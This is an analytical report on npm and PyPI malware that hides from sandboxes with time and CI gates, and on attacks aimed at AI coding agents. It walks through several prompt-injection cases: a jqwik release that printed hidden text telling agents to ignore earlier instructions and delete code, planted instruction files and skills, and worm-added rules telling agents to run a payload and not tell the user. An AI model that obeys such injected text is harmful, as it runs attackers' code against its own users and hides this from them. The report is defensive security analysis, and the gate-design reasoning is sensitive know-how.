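Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, says that most malware sandboxes run a sample for 30 to 120 seconds. The second stage waits at least 48 hours, and a 30-second run could end before even the first stage had started. Raj argues that a sandbox report would show only "relatively benign-looking credential harvesting", but a package that collects passwords and wallet keys should fail any review. A sandbox that recorded file access and ran long enough to observe the first stage therefore had good reason to reject the package, even though the delay hid how the worm spread and persisted.

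The sources disagree about what left a developer's machine before the second stage. SC Media reports that the first stage sent npm and GitHub tokens along with the cryptocurrency keys. According to SafeDep's analysis of the code, the first stage sent only the cryptocurrency keys, and Raj also says the general upload happened in the second stage. If SafeDep and Raj are right, a developer who removed the package on the first day may have kept the tokens from the attackers. It would still be unwise to rely on this, and replacing a token takes little effort.

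Static analysis could still detect the packages despite the time gate. Raj, whose company sells a scanner, reports that the scanner flagged them two to five minutes after publication. The warning signs included a large obfuscated file that decrypted and ran itself, and a publisher who had released several imitation packages in a short time. The second stage was encrypted, but its key was in the same file, split into two parts, so SafeDep's analysts could read the code without waiting two days. They also found settings that the author had apparently left in for testing, including one that skipped the long delay.

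The gate caused more trouble for defenders who monitor machines in use. CrowdStrike points out that the harmful behaviour could start days after installation, and if a company has deleted its detailed activity logs by then, nobody can easily connect the two. Of the 14 worm behaviours CrowdStrike studied, nine produced a usable signal and only two were distinctive enough to justify an alert to customers. CrowdStrike rejected candidate alerts mainly because legitimate development tools do the same things, such as publishing packages and changing repositories, thousands of times a day. The delay explains only a small part of the low count.

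The campaign seems to have been unfinished, so it is hard to judge how well the design would have worked at scale. SafeDep found one package that lacked its payload file. CrowdStrike describes a function that destroys the user's files if the worm can neither spread nor send out data, but SafeDep and Raj found it switched off in their samples.

### Why a short-lived runner invites immediate action

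The difference between the two kinds of machine comes largely from how long they last. A delayed payload can run on a runner only if the delay is shorter than the runner's lifetime. A job that tests a small project might take ten minutes, so a payload delayed by 48 hours would never run there. The next job would not change this, because a new runner normally installs the package again, which restarts any delay measured from installation.

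Attackers have another reason to act immediately on runners that hold publishing tokens, because a worm needs those tokens to spread. Some tokens expire when the job ends, and each newly infected package may run on many other runners within the hour.

Acting immediately is also less risky on a runner than on a laptop. Nobody is watching the runner to notice a slow install, and a burst of network traffic or a new package release may look like part of the job. CrowdStrike calls the worm's method of spreading "functionally identical to a release pipeline". On a laptop, the developer might notice a loud fan, a slow terminal or an unfamiliar process, so the attacker gains more by working quietly or waiting until the installation is no longer fresh in the developer's memory.

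This reasoning applies less well to the permanent runners that some companies keep on their own servers. These runners can hold publishing tokens and also last long enough for a delayed payload to run. SANDWORM_MODE skipped its delay whenever it recognised a CI service, so it apparently did not distinguish permanent runners from temporary ones.

### What later worms kept

Mini Shai-Hulud, a 2026 relative of the earlier worms, also behaved differently on CI runners and laptops. According to the security company Upwind, it ran openly in CI and moved to the background elsewhere. It also exited if it detected Russian language settings. An earlier check tested whether the worm was running in the CI system of a single project, intercom-node. If so, it began to spread from there. The attackers presumably expected that project's runner to have permission to publish its packages.

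In April 2026, another wave used a malicious package that posed as the command-line version of the Bitwarden password manager. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the package stole credentials from both CI systems and developers' workstations.

On 11 May, Mini Shai-Hulud reached TanStack, a widely used family of JavaScript packages. VentureBeat reports that the malware published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The blogger karmine05 (2026) writes that it moved silently to the background during installation, so this part of Shai-Hulud 2.0's design was apparently still in use six months later.

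The TanStack wave also acted differently depending on the type of machine. VentureBeat says that on Linux runners it read secrets from the memory of the runner's software, including secrets that the CI service hides in its logs. On developers' machines, it installed a background service that survived restarts and added itself to the settings of an editor and an AI coding tool, so it could start again after the developer removed the package.

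In the same wave, a background process also deleted the home directory if the victim revoked the stolen tokens before isolating the machine. Because the defender's action triggers the deletion, a sandbox would miss it unless someone revoked a token during the test. It is therefore safer to disconnect the machine before revoking the tokens, though the reverse order might be sensible with an ordinary credential thief.

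### CI as a prize and CI as a place to avoid

Shai-Hulud 2.0 and SANDWORM_MODE acted sooner when they found evidence that they were running in CI. Both worms were designed to steal the tokens stored on build machines. The SolarWinds attackers had also targeted a build machine, but to alter the software it produced.

Other attackers avoid CI. On 29 May, Microsoft (2026) described 33 npm packages that used dependency confusion to profile developers' environments. They came from three publisher accounts, which Microsoft attributes to a single operator. An install script downloaded a second program that collected environment variables and other details about the machine. The list of the malware's capabilities, which Redgem reposted, includes "environment detection and bypass" for CI. The wording is ambiguous, but most likely means the malware skipped its usual actions in CI.

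Avoiding CI makes sense for an operator who wants to learn about people and company networks. A hosted runner reveals little about either, and profiles from thousands of nearly identical runners would make the useful ones harder to find. Some automated scanners may also resemble CI runners, so skipping CI could keep the malware out of their reports. The packages were only gathering information at this stage, but the attackers could start a full attack later by changing a setting on their server. TeamPCP Cloud Stealer, by contrast, skipped only its persistence script on GitHub Actions.

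These differences affect what a defender would see in a sandbox. The table gives the likely results of a two-minute run, based on the published descriptions. The assumed sandbox has a network connection and some decoy credentials, installs and loads the package, and keeps recording after the install command ends.

| Malware | CI variables absent | CI variables present |
|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud 2.0 | A normal-looking install, with theft in the background | Theft during the install |
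| SANDWORM_MODE | Theft of some secrets, but no second stage | Both stages |
| The 33 packages that Microsoft described | Collection of details about the machine | Probably little or nothing |

A sandbox that always looks like a CI runner would reveal the most of SANDWORM_MODE but could miss the 33 packages entirely. Leaving out the CI variables would expose those packages but hide the worm's second stage. The Checkmarx campaign's filter depended on details such as the sandbox's user name, so a sandbox on the filter's list could have recorded nothing with either setting.

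## Can code tell that an AI agent is running it, and do attackers use this?

Code can often tell that an AI coding agent is running it, because many agents label their environments much as continuous integration (CI) services do. Attackers have used CI labels to decide when their code should act. Searches of the web, news reports and research papers up to early December 2026 found no confirmed malicious package that uses an agent's label in this way. Attackers have instead planted files that make agents and code editors run a payload when someone opens a project.

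### How an agent runs a command

The language model in a coding agent produces only text, so when a task calls for the date package, it writes a request containing the install command. The program around the model may ask the user for approval. It then passes the command to a shell, the program that runs typed commands, and adds the output to the text the model reads next. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which the agent observes the current state, chooses a step, acts and observes the result.

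On a developer's own machine, an agent's commands normally run under the developer's account. Docker, a company that makes container software, writes that "the agent runs as you" and that nothing stands between the model's decision and the shell. That is true of an agent with no sandbox and no approval prompts. Many products offer both protections, but users can often turn them off.

If the agent sets an environment variable before it opens the shell, the package manager inherits that variable, and so does any lifecycle script the package manager starts. The date package could therefore read a variable that identifies an agent as easily as one that identifies a CI service.

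### Why agents announce themselves

Command-line tools cause some of the same problems for agents as for CI runners. A tool may show a moving progress bar, which clutters the model's input, or open a long result in a viewer that waits for a keypress. If the tool detects that an agent is running it, it can print plain text and skip interactive prompts.

Several open-source libraries help tool authors detect AI agents. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, publishes one called detect-agent. Version 1.0.0, from September 2025, recognised six products by name, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. It also supported AI_AGENT, a variable that any agent's maker can set to the name of its tool and that Vercel is promoting as a common standard. The uses Vercel suggests are harmless, such as writing more detailed logs or counting how often agents run a program.

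Socket's *agent-cli-detector* page, which covers a similar library, listed 16 supported agents and 2.6 million weekly downloads in August 2026. The library can also report the current session's identifier for half of these agents. By default it reads only environment variables. It can also check parent processes, but this feature is labeled experimental because some sandboxes block the command it needs and process names vary.

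A third library, agenthint, gives each result a confidence between 0 and 1. Its project page, PyPI's *agenthint*, explains that one of the variables the library reads is present in every workspace on the coding site Replit, even when a person is typing. The library may also miss an agent that sets no marker, and users can force detection on or off. The page therefore warns that "Detection is advisory" and that developers should never treat it as a security boundary.

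If a company ignored that warning and blocked every package-publishing command that carried an agent marker, a malicious package running under the agent could remove the marker before starting the command, making it appear to come from a person. An attacker who relies on markers has the same problem, because a defender can add or remove them before running a suspect package. Switching off agenthint's detection would not hide the markers from a program that reads them directly.

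### Two opposite gates

An attacker could use the marker in either direction. Write a(e) = 1 if environment e contains an agent marker and 0 if it does not. The two simplest gates are:

- g(e) = 1 − a(e), which keeps the payload quiet under an agent
- g(e) = a(e), which runs the payload only under an agent

The table uses the date package again, with its harmless "hello" as the payload.

| Where the package runs | Marker | Quiet under an agent | Only under an agent |
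|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tests it in an agent sandbox | Yes | date | date, hello |
| An agent installs and runs it on a laptop | Yes | date | date, hello |
| A developer runs it on the same laptop | No | date, hello | date |
| A CI runner with no agent | No | date, hello | date |
| An ordinary analysis sandbox | No | date, hello | date |

A payload that stays inactive when it detects an agent would suit an attacker who expects developers to have agents try out new packages. The agent installs the date package in its sandbox, runs the tests, finds nothing wrong and recommends it. The next day the developer starts the project from an ordinary terminal, which has no marker of an agent, and the payload runs with access to the developer's files. The attacker would lose little by waiting if the agent's sandbox held no secrets.

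However, an ordinary analysis sandbox has no agent marker either, so the payload would run there. A company that runs new releases in such a sandbox could see the payload before any agent had tried the package. The attacker could add a second condition to avoid analysis sandboxes, but that condition would then provide most of the concealment. The gate also fails if the agent notices it in the source code. And if a developer leaves all further work to the agent, the payload might never run.

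The agent-only gate would be harder to detect because an agent may install packages while nobody is watching, and an analyst who tried the same package in an ordinary sandbox or terminal would see only dates. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that agents had installed unvetted software inside corporate networks. Researchers had found references to unclaimed names in llms.txt files on 120 domains. Websites publish these files to guide language models. If an attacker claimed one of those names, an agent following the outdated file could install whatever the attacker put there.

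Yet a defender could satisfy the agent-only check by setting the right variable. The attacker would also lose every victim who was not using a recognised agent. In the Shai-Hulud 2.0 attack, for example, such a check would have excluded every CI runner without an agent marker. On a laptop without a sandbox, a package can usually read the same SSH keys whether a person or an agent started it, so the check would help a credential thief hide but would not give the thief more access.

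A payload that consists of instructions for an AI agent does nothing until an agent reads it. It is therefore useless against other victims, and attackers have little reason to add a check for an agent.

### What the public record contains

Researchers have shown that attacks of this general kind are possible. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) describes a new way malware could recognise that it is being analysed, by checking for traces that AI tools leave on a machine and that sandboxes may lack. *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (Udinmwen, July 2026) reports a demonstration in which Claude Code ran a hidden attack while trying to fix an error.

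No package has been confirmed to use either gate, but this is stronger evidence against attackers using the quiet gate than the agent-only gate. The quiet gate would open in ordinary sandboxes, so if attackers were using it widely, someone would probably have reported it by now. An agent-only gate would stay closed in those sandboxes, so a package that used one could have passed as harmless.

At least one attacker who targeted AI tools wrote malware that checked the victim's language settings rather than whether an AI agent was running it. Security Boulevard's *The Butlerian Jihad* (2026) analyses the malicious Bitwarden package of April 2026, which carried about 3.5 kilobytes of text to inject into AI assistants. Its main file first checked for Russian language settings and exited if it found them.

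The closest published case to an agent-only gate is a protest by a software maintainer. On 25 May 2026, version 1.10.0 of jqwik, a Java testing library, began printing a request to ignore earlier instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. According to *protestware for coding agents* (2026), the library then printed a control sequence that erases the line on an interactive terminal. A person at a terminal would not see the request, but all of it would appear in test output captured by an agent, a CI log or a code editor's test panel.

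The code prints the same characters everywhere, without checking for an agent marker, and the environments differ only in how they display them. Any harm depends on a model obeying the sentence. An attacker could get much of the benefit of an agent-only gate this way, and an analyst looking for a suspicious condition in the code would find none. But any sandbox that recorded the raw output would capture the sentence, whether or not it had an agent marker.

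The maintainer opposes generative AI on ethical grounds and did not hide the change. The release notes strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents, and the function that printed the sentence was named after its purpose. A user found it two days after the release. Snyk, a security company, calls it protestware and "not a real attack", and advises people who build agents to treat the output of other tools as untrusted. An attacker could use tool output in the same way.

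One malicious attempt to steer an agent with text came to light in October. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the security company Forever Security described an instruction file in a Downloads folder meant to make Codex install a malicious package. The attack works only on machines where an agent reads the file and follows it.

### Malicious agent skills

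Attackers can also reach agents through skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Skills run with the user's permissions. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for malicious skills among 98,380 collected from two community registries in January 2026.

Liu and colleagues first searched the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as downloading a script and running it, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in a container with fake credentials, for up to 60 seconds at a time, and recorded its network traffic, file access and system calls. Two researchers reviewed by hand the 762 candidates that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. The registries have since removed all 157.

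Some of the confirmed skills checked their environment. One, Stealth Ops, downloaded a second payload only if it had administrator access, the machine had a production host name and the time was outside working hours. This combines a target gate with a time gate, and an ordinary test container is unlikely to meet all three conditions. Two other skills stayed dormant until they received a codeword. Liu and colleagues report no skill that checked for an agent marker.

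A malicious skill has little need to check for a marker that an agent is running it, because its instructions are written for an agent to follow. Of the 632 security problems that Liu and colleagues labelled, 84% were in the skills' main instruction files and under 9% were in executable code. A script inside a skill could still use a marker to hide its behaviour from an analyst who ran it by hand.

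The absence of marker checks among these 157 skills is weaker evidence than it may appear. One publisher produced 85 of them from a single template, so the sample reflects far fewer than 157 separate decisions about whether to use such a check. Testing could also have missed some checks. If the containers had no agent markers, code that runs only when it detects an agent would have stayed inactive, and the skill would have been confirmed as malicious only if it did something else malicious.

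Two other figures in the study are easy to misread. Conditional triggers made up 18.4% of the hidden features that Liu and colleagues recorded, which does not mean that 18.4% of the skills had one. The researchers also reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed, and judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers. If that rate held for all the unconfirmed candidates, there would be about 3,850 dormant skills among them, some 25 times the confirmed number.

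That figure is not a reliable count of malware, because it comes from reading code that never showed the behaviour in question, and the search patterns also matched legitimate scripts that read a service's access key from an environment variable. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues say that the unconfirmed candidates include an "unknown number" of dormant threats, which is the safer conclusion. The 157 confirmed cases are a minimum, and the study cannot show how much higher the true total is.

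Yang and colleagues tested how readily agents act on installed malicious skills. They used six language models to turn 471 real shell commands into 2,826 harmless-looking skills, then gave the skills to two agents. Gemini CLI tried to run the malicious command in about 96% of its runs, and Qwen Code in 72% to 74%. An agent explicitly recognised a safety problem in only 2% of all runs. Because the skills were made for the study, the results show what an attacker could achieve with these two agents, but not how common such skills are.

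### When opening a project starts the payload

In 2026, attackers began to make wide use of project configuration files that run a command at a set moment, such as the start of an agent session. Agents and code editors both support such files, and teams use them to give everyone on a project the same setup. The files are stored with the project's code, so anyone who can change the code can usually add one.

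Miasma, a variant of the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, used stolen GitHub access to add such files to other people's projects. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, published on 6 June, examines a change the worm made to mantine-datatable, a component for displaying tables on web pages. The change looked like a routine update by GitHub's automation. It added a hidden program that stole credentials and five other files that existed only to start it. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes how each of the five worked.

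| Tool | Planted file | What sets it off | How the payload starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | .claude/settings.json | A session begins | The tool runs the command |
| Gemini CLI | .gemini/settings.json | A session begins | The tool runs the command |
| VS Code | .vscode/tasks.json | Someone opens the folder | The editor runs the command |
| Cursor | .cursor/rules/setup.mdc | The agent reads the project's rules | The model follows a written instruction |
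| npm | package.json | Someone runs the tests | npm runs the command |

None of these files has to check which tool is present. The Claude Code file, for example, does nothing until Claude Code opens the project. A gate usually narrows the set of machines on which a payload runs, but here each extra file widened it, because the attacker wanted the payload to start whichever tool the next developer used.

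To a tester, this can still look like a gate. A sandbox that downloaded the project and installed its packages would record nothing unusual from these five files, and adding an agent marker would make no difference because no code reads it. The tester would have to open the project in one of the tools, run its tests or start the configured command directly. Reading the files is easier, because they contain the command in plain text. SafeDep notes that the 4.3-megabyte payload file was too large for GitHub's code search to index, but the small files that launched it were searchable.

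SafeDep and Fogel differ on how much warning a developer gets. SafeDep says most commands of this kind run only after the developer accepts a one-time prompt to trust the project, while Fogel says several of the planted commands run with no prompt. They may differ partly because they mean different prompts, since Fogel says Claude Code's usual approval of individual commands does not cover those that run when a session starts. Datadog Security Labs also warns that an unfamiliar project may be able to run code as soon as someone trusts it, before they type a request to the agent.

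A trust prompt gives little protection against a worm that arrives through a colleague's account, because the developer is asked about a familiar project from trustworthy people and has good reason to accept. Fogel writes that administrators routinely disable such prompts on CI runners, so the payload can run unattended with access to the runner's secrets.

Attacks that use commands call for different defences from those that use written instructions. A command in a settings file runs however the model interprets it. The Cursor file contained only text, so the model had to act on it for the attack to work. Fogel considers direct commands more reliable, partly because Claude Code has defences that may expose injected text to the user. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that text can also work very often, at least against agents without effective defences.

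SafeDep counts 121 repositories affected by the worm, and Fogel reports that it reached 73 belonging to Microsoft. Fogel's company, Pillar Security, also studied a later version called Hades, whose payload looked for the configuration files of 14 AI tools and included text meant to mislead AI reviewers. A program that the attackers had stored on GitHub listed "claude" as its author. Anyone can write any name in that field, and the entry had no digital signature, so it is not evidence that an AI agent wrote or published the malware.

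Cleaning the infected project may not be enough, because the worm also searched the developer's home directory for the settings of AI tools, according to Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026). Where it could, it added its command after the existing ones, so the developer's own setup kept working. A command in a user's general settings can run in every project that person opens, including ones the worm has never touched. For some tools that read written rules, the worm added an instruction to run its program and not tell the user.

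*Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026) describes a further wave that affected more than 800 npm packages. It was published on 5 August, less than a month after npm stopped running lifecycle scripts by default. The malware added a VS Code task and a Claude Code session command to every project branch (a parallel version of the code) it could change. A developer who cleaned only the main branch could therefore set off the payload again by switching to another.

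Yassin and Rapoport present this wave as evidence that npm's change was not enough. They are right, because the change has no effect on commands that an editor or agent runs. It is less clear whether the change pushed attackers towards the technique. Miasma was planting the same kinds of files in early June, and in May the malware in the TanStack wave had added itself to the settings of an editor and an AI coding tool. Attackers seem to have adopted the technique while install scripts still worked, probably because it gave them a second way onto a machine and let them stay there after the package was removed.

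Other attackers have used the same opening. SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* describes packages that contained a malicious program and a Claude Code settings file. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports that on 29 October 2026, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in Cursor's marketplace. An attacker who publishes malware as an add-on for an AI tool targets that tool's users without having to write a check for the tool into the code.

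Fogel advises developers to treat these configuration files as untrusted code and to read them before opening a newly downloaded project in an AI tool. VS Code's Restricted Mode blocks automatic tasks while they do this, and companies can set Claude Code to ignore any session commands that their administrators have not approved. Reading only the configuration files can miss a hidden command, however. Datadog Security Labs lists many other places where a project can hide one, including development-container settings, files that a programming language loads at startup, and ordinary programs. A reviewer has to check all of them because an attacker needs only one.

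## How common are these checks, and how well do current scanners cope?

Environment checks are rare in the malicious packages that defenders have caught. In a large study of npm malware, 81 of 6,420 packages (1.3%) had one, and the average scanner caught those packages only about half as often as it caught malware in general. But defenders are less likely to catch a package whose check works, so nobody knows how common these checks are among all malicious packages.

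### Triggers and disguises in known packages

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, keeps a public collection of reports on malicious packages. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Tan, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,272 of these packages to choose realistic attacks for an experiment on monitoring. The packages came from npm, PyPI (the main registry for Python code) and the registries for Ruby and Rust. Tan and colleagues labelled each package from its written description, so their counts miss any check that the description leaves out.

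Of the 16,223 packages labeled with a trigger, 15,583 act when someone installs them and 594 when someone downloads them. The other 46 (0.3%) have a different trigger. Of the 6,443 packages labeled with a hiding method, 6,360 (98.7%) use encoding or obfuscation. Most of these use Base64, a standard encoding that writes data as ordinary characters and that anyone can quickly reverse.

Some of the 99.7% of packages may still have a gate, because the trigger label records only when the code starts. Code that starts during installation can check where it is running before doing anything else. Shai-Hulud 2.0, for example, started from an install script and then looked for CI variables. The figures do suggest that a sandbox that only installs packages would at least start the malicious code in nearly all of them.

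For *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025) read the code of 370 packages, drawn at random from a collection of 9,536 malicious Python packages, and labelled every statement that did something suspicious. In a pilot, labelling one package took 75 to 120 minutes. They found 2,962 instances of 47 kinds of behaviour, 86% of them in setup.py, a file that can run during installation.

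One of the 47 kinds is the "conditional payload trigger", with 70 instances, or 2.4% of the total. A package can contain several instances, so at most 70 packages (19% of the sample) have such a trigger, and the number could be far lower. Ryan and colleagues define the category as code that runs only on particular operating systems, which leaves out checks for CI variables, user names or dates. Some of those checks may be in other categories, such as the 217 instances of code that collects information about the system.

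Many of the operating-system checks probably have a practical purpose, since a Windows program will not normally run on Linux and the attempt might produce an error that the victim notices. Whatever the reason for the check, a payload that runs only on Windows does nothing in a Linux sandbox, so a suspect package is worth running on both systems.

### Evasion in 6,420 npm packages

In *Understanding NPM Malicious Package Detection*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted evasion techniques and tested scanners against them. They gathered 9,551 malicious releases from five research collections and from mirror sites that still held copies of packages npm had deleted. After they removed duplicates and empty placeholders, three experts reviewed the remaining 7,787 and rejected 1,367 as not malicious. That is more than one in six, a reason for caution about unreviewed collections. The final set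 has 6,420 releases of 4,286 different packages, and the study counts each release as a package.

About 80% of the packages used none of the eight evasion techniques that Guo and colleagues looked for. The table shows how many packages used each technique. A package can appear in more than one row.

| Technique | What the code does | Packages |
|---|---|---|
| String obfuscation | Disguises names and text | 541 |
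| Encoding | Stores code or data in a form such as Base64 | 373 |
| Silent error handling | Hides errors that might alert the user | 366 |
| Hook abuse | Runs from a lifecycle script to act before other checks | 352 |
| Code structure obfuscation | Scrambles the order and layout of the program | 309 |
| Environment detection | Checks where it is running | 81 |
| Anti-analysis | Resists examination, for example by refusing to run if someone has altered it | 42 |
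| Trace cleanup | Deletes evidence | 31 |

The 80% figure could change a lot under a stricter or looser definition of evasion. Install scripts launched the attack in 4,636 of the packages, but only 352 are labeled as hook abuse. The counts for environment detection and anti-analysis depend less on the definition. At most 123 packages, or 1.9%, used either technique.

Guo and colleagues say the numbers are low because npm does not require a scan before publication, so simple attacks work well enough. This is plausible, especially for an attacker who publishes hundreds of throwaway packages and needs only a few victims. But the study did not test this explanation, and the numbers would also be low if the collection lacked packages from more careful attackers.

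The number of packages using any evasion technique rose from 94 (up to 2020) to 358 (in 2024–25). But the collection grew faster, from 249 packages to 1,622, so the share using one fell from about 38% to 22%. Encoding declined most clearly, from 19.3% to 2.3%, while hook abuse rose from 2.9% in 2023 to 9.4% in 2024–25.

Environment detection appears to have declined too. It was in 29 of the 249 packages from the earliest period, or 11.6%. The study doesn't give yearly figures after that because the technique dropped out of each period's top five, but there were only 52 other cases, including any in undated packages. At most 52 of the 5,739 packages dated 2021 or later, or less than 1%, therefore had such a check. The early figure comes from a small sample, and a single attacker publishing the same code under 20 names could account for most of it.

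### What the scanners caught

The March 2026 version of the study tested 13 variants of eight tools on the malicious packages and on 7,288 popular harmless ones. The table shows every tool, with both modes of Packj and one variant each of SAP and MalPacDetector.

| Tool | What it examines | Malicious packages caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | Code patterns, data flow and install scripts | 89.9% | 97.0% |
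| OSSGadget | Text patterns | 91.6% | 50.4% |
| GENIE | Data flow through the code | 46.1% | 99.8% |
| Packj, static mode | Use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 50.4% |
| Packj, trace mode | Behaviour while the package runs | 95.5% | 56.8% |
| SAP, decision tree | Statistical features of the files | 65.6% | 99.9% |
| MalPacDetector, SVM | 24 security-related features of the code | 73.8% | 98.0% |
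| Cerebro | Sequences of behaviour in the code | 58.8% | 99.2% |
| SocketAI | The code, as read by a large language model | 44.4% | 98.2% |

Most of the differences come from how much evidence a tool requires before it raises an alert. Harmless and malicious packages use many of the same functions to read files, start programs and contact servers. Packj's static mode flags any package that uses a sensitive function, so it catches nearly all the malware but also flags 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless packages. GENIE's rule for one kind of theft requires at least three kinds of system information to flow to the same web request. GENIE almost never raises a false alarm, but that rule misses packages that steal only one or two kinds.

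SocketAI's low score is weak evidence of what language models can do now. Guo and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. In one stage of SocketAI, the model has to challenge its own findings, which often turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. SocketAI also reads at most 20 files per package.

Averaged over all 13 variants, the tools caught about 74% of the malicious packages. The average fell to 54% for packages with anti-analysis techniques and 39% for those with environment detection, the lowest of the eight categories. Guo and colleagues labelled techniques in real malware, so these figures compare different packages, not the same package with and without a check. The 81 packages with environment detection may have been harder to catch for other reasons, such as their age or the kind of data they stole.

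A stronger reason to doubt that the checks caused the low score is that only one of the 13 variants, Packj's trace mode, runs the package. The other 12 examine files, where an unmet condition does not hide the payload. The 39% therefore mostly measures how well tools recognise this kind of malware by its code, and is very weak evidence of how often a check lets malware evade a sandbox.

### Evasion and the level at which a tool looks

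Guo and colleagues conclude that evasion succeeds or fails depending on "whether the technique targets the same abstraction level as the detector". Obfuscation is their clearest example. Replacing every meaningful name in a program with a random string changes the text a lot, but the program still calls the same functions. Cerebro and two of SAP's variants, which depend on text or structure, caught only about 26% of the packages with string or code structure obfuscation. Packj's static mode, which looks for the functions, caught 86%.

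The gap was even larger for packages that use anti-analysis. The same two SAP variants and Cerebro caught about two of the 42 packages (5%), while Packj's static mode caught all of them. Guo and colleagues attribute this to Packj watching system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. They argue that tools that read code miss anti-analysis and environment detection because the checks look like ordinary system queries, while tools that watch system calls catch them.

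Packj's results are weak support for this argument. According to the study, its static mode searches a package for 56 sensitive functions, so it does not watch system calls. It also flagged 86% of harmless packages, the same share as for obfuscated malware, so an alert did not help users judge whether an obfuscated package was malicious. Catching all 42 anti-analysis packages is unremarkable too, because a tool that catches 98.7% of malware in general would catch any 42 malicious packages without a miss about 57% of the time, if each result were independent.

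Different tools do fail in different ways, but the study gets the weakness of system-call monitoring backwards for environment gates. A closed gate does not stop a tool that reads code, but a tool that watches system calls records the payload only if the gate opens. If the gate stays closed, that tool can still catch a check that makes noticeable system calls, such as one that lists every running process, but not a check that only reads an environment variable, which makes no system call.

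Combining tools can help when they miss different packages. Flagging every package that either GuardDog or SocketAI reports catches 95.1% of the malware, and 96.5% of the alerts are correct, even though SocketAI is the weakest tool by itself. Pairing GuardDog with Packj's static mode in the same way adds about 6,000 false alarms. Combining tools would not help against a check that hides the payload from both, for instance by downloading it from a server that does not send it to analysts.

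Adding many evasion techniques may also make a malicious package easier to catch. Packages with two or three techniques were caught by fewer tools than packages with one, but those with four or more were caught by the most tools. Heavy obfuscation leaves long scrambled strings and decoding routines that few legitimate packages contain.

Some scanners had more trouble with simple malware than with evasive malware. SAP's decision tree caught 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023, while obfuscation became less common. The average malicious package made 12.5 sensitive function calls in 2021 and 6.8 in 2023, so the tool had less to recognise. In 1,362 packages, the attack was in the install script and none of the JavaScript files was malicious. If such a script downloads and runs a program, any environment check may be in that program or on the attacker's server,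 where a count based on package code would miss it.

### Tests with altered packages and live releases

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) did alter packages to test scanners in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*. They ran 1,050 malicious and 1,019 harmless Python packages through an obfuscation program that renamed variables, encoded text and rearranged the code. Their scanner, PyGuard, which combines a language model with a library of known behaviour patterns, classified 98.28% of the altered packages correctly, compared with 99.50% of packages in the main test. This is good evidence that a scanner can handle a common kind of obfuscation. It doesn't test environment gates, because the program changed how the code looked but not where it would run.

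Results from balanced test sets can also make scanners look more practical than they are. Almost half the packages in the npm study were malicious, whereas the share on a real registry is tiny. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial on 91,949 PyPI packages, in which a scanner found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day, or about one in every thousand scanned. It raised only two false alarms a day because the researchers had tuned it to flag about 0.1% of harmless packages.

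GuardDog flagged 179 of the 7,288 harmless packages in the npm study, or 2.5%. At that rate, it would have raised about 2,260 false alarms in the PyPI trial, or 61 a day. That estimate is probably too high, since the npm study selected popular packages, which tend to set off more alerts than ordinary ones. Still, it shows why a registry can't simply make a scanner more sensitive to catch gated code.

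The PyPI trial cannot show how many malicious packages the scanner missed, because researchers learn about a miss in a live trial only if somebody else finds the package later. They can count the misses in a test set, where someone has already labelled the malware.

### A successful gate lowers its own count

All the counts above come from packages that somebody caught. Suppose attackers publish 1,000 malicious packages and 100 of them have an environment gate. Defenders catch 810 of the 900 packages without a gate (90%) and 20 of the 100 with one (20%). Only 2.4% of the 830 packages they caught have a gate, although the true share is 10%.

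Now suppose the attackers improve their gates, so that defenders catch only 5% of the gated packages. The new collection has 815 packages, of which five, or 0.6%, have a gate. Gates are just as common as before, but they seem much rarer because defenders miss more of the packages that have them. The decline in environment detection in the npm study, from 11.6% to less than 1%, could have the same cause, or it could be a real change in what attackers do.

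The size of the error depends on how much a gate helps a package escape. Write q for the share of gated packages in a collection, p for their share among all malicious packages, and r for the catch rate of packages without a gate divided by the catch rate of packages with one. Then:

- p / (1 − p) = r × q / (1 − q)

The table applies this to the 81 packages with environment detection among the 6,420 in the npm study.

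| If defenders catch packages without a check… | True share with a check |
|---|---|
| as often as those with one (r = 1) | 1.3% |
| twice as often (r = 2) | 2.5% |
| 10 times as often (r = 10) | 11% |
| 50 times as often (r = 50) | 39% |

The scanner results give a rough estimate of r. The tools caught 74% of all the malicious packages and 39% of those with environment detection, a ratio of 1.9, which would put the true share at about 2.4%. But that ratio comes almost entirely from tools that do not run the code, and only from packages that someone had already caught, so it leaves out the checks that worked best. The real ratio could be much higher. It could also be below 1 if analysts tend to notice strange checks, in which case the collection would exaggerate how common such checks are.

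Scanners appear to have shaped these collections. Only 68 of the 6,420 npm packages escaped both GuardDog and OSSGadget. Guo and colleagues report in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* that only 64 of 8,543 malicious Python packages escaped all four of the tools they used. The more likely reason is that packages the tools miss seldom get into a collection, though it is possible that existing tools together catch 99% of all malware. Some of the npm packages came from a collection of malware that Datadog had found with its own detection rules. Datadog also makes GuardDog, so this probably raises GuardDog's score.

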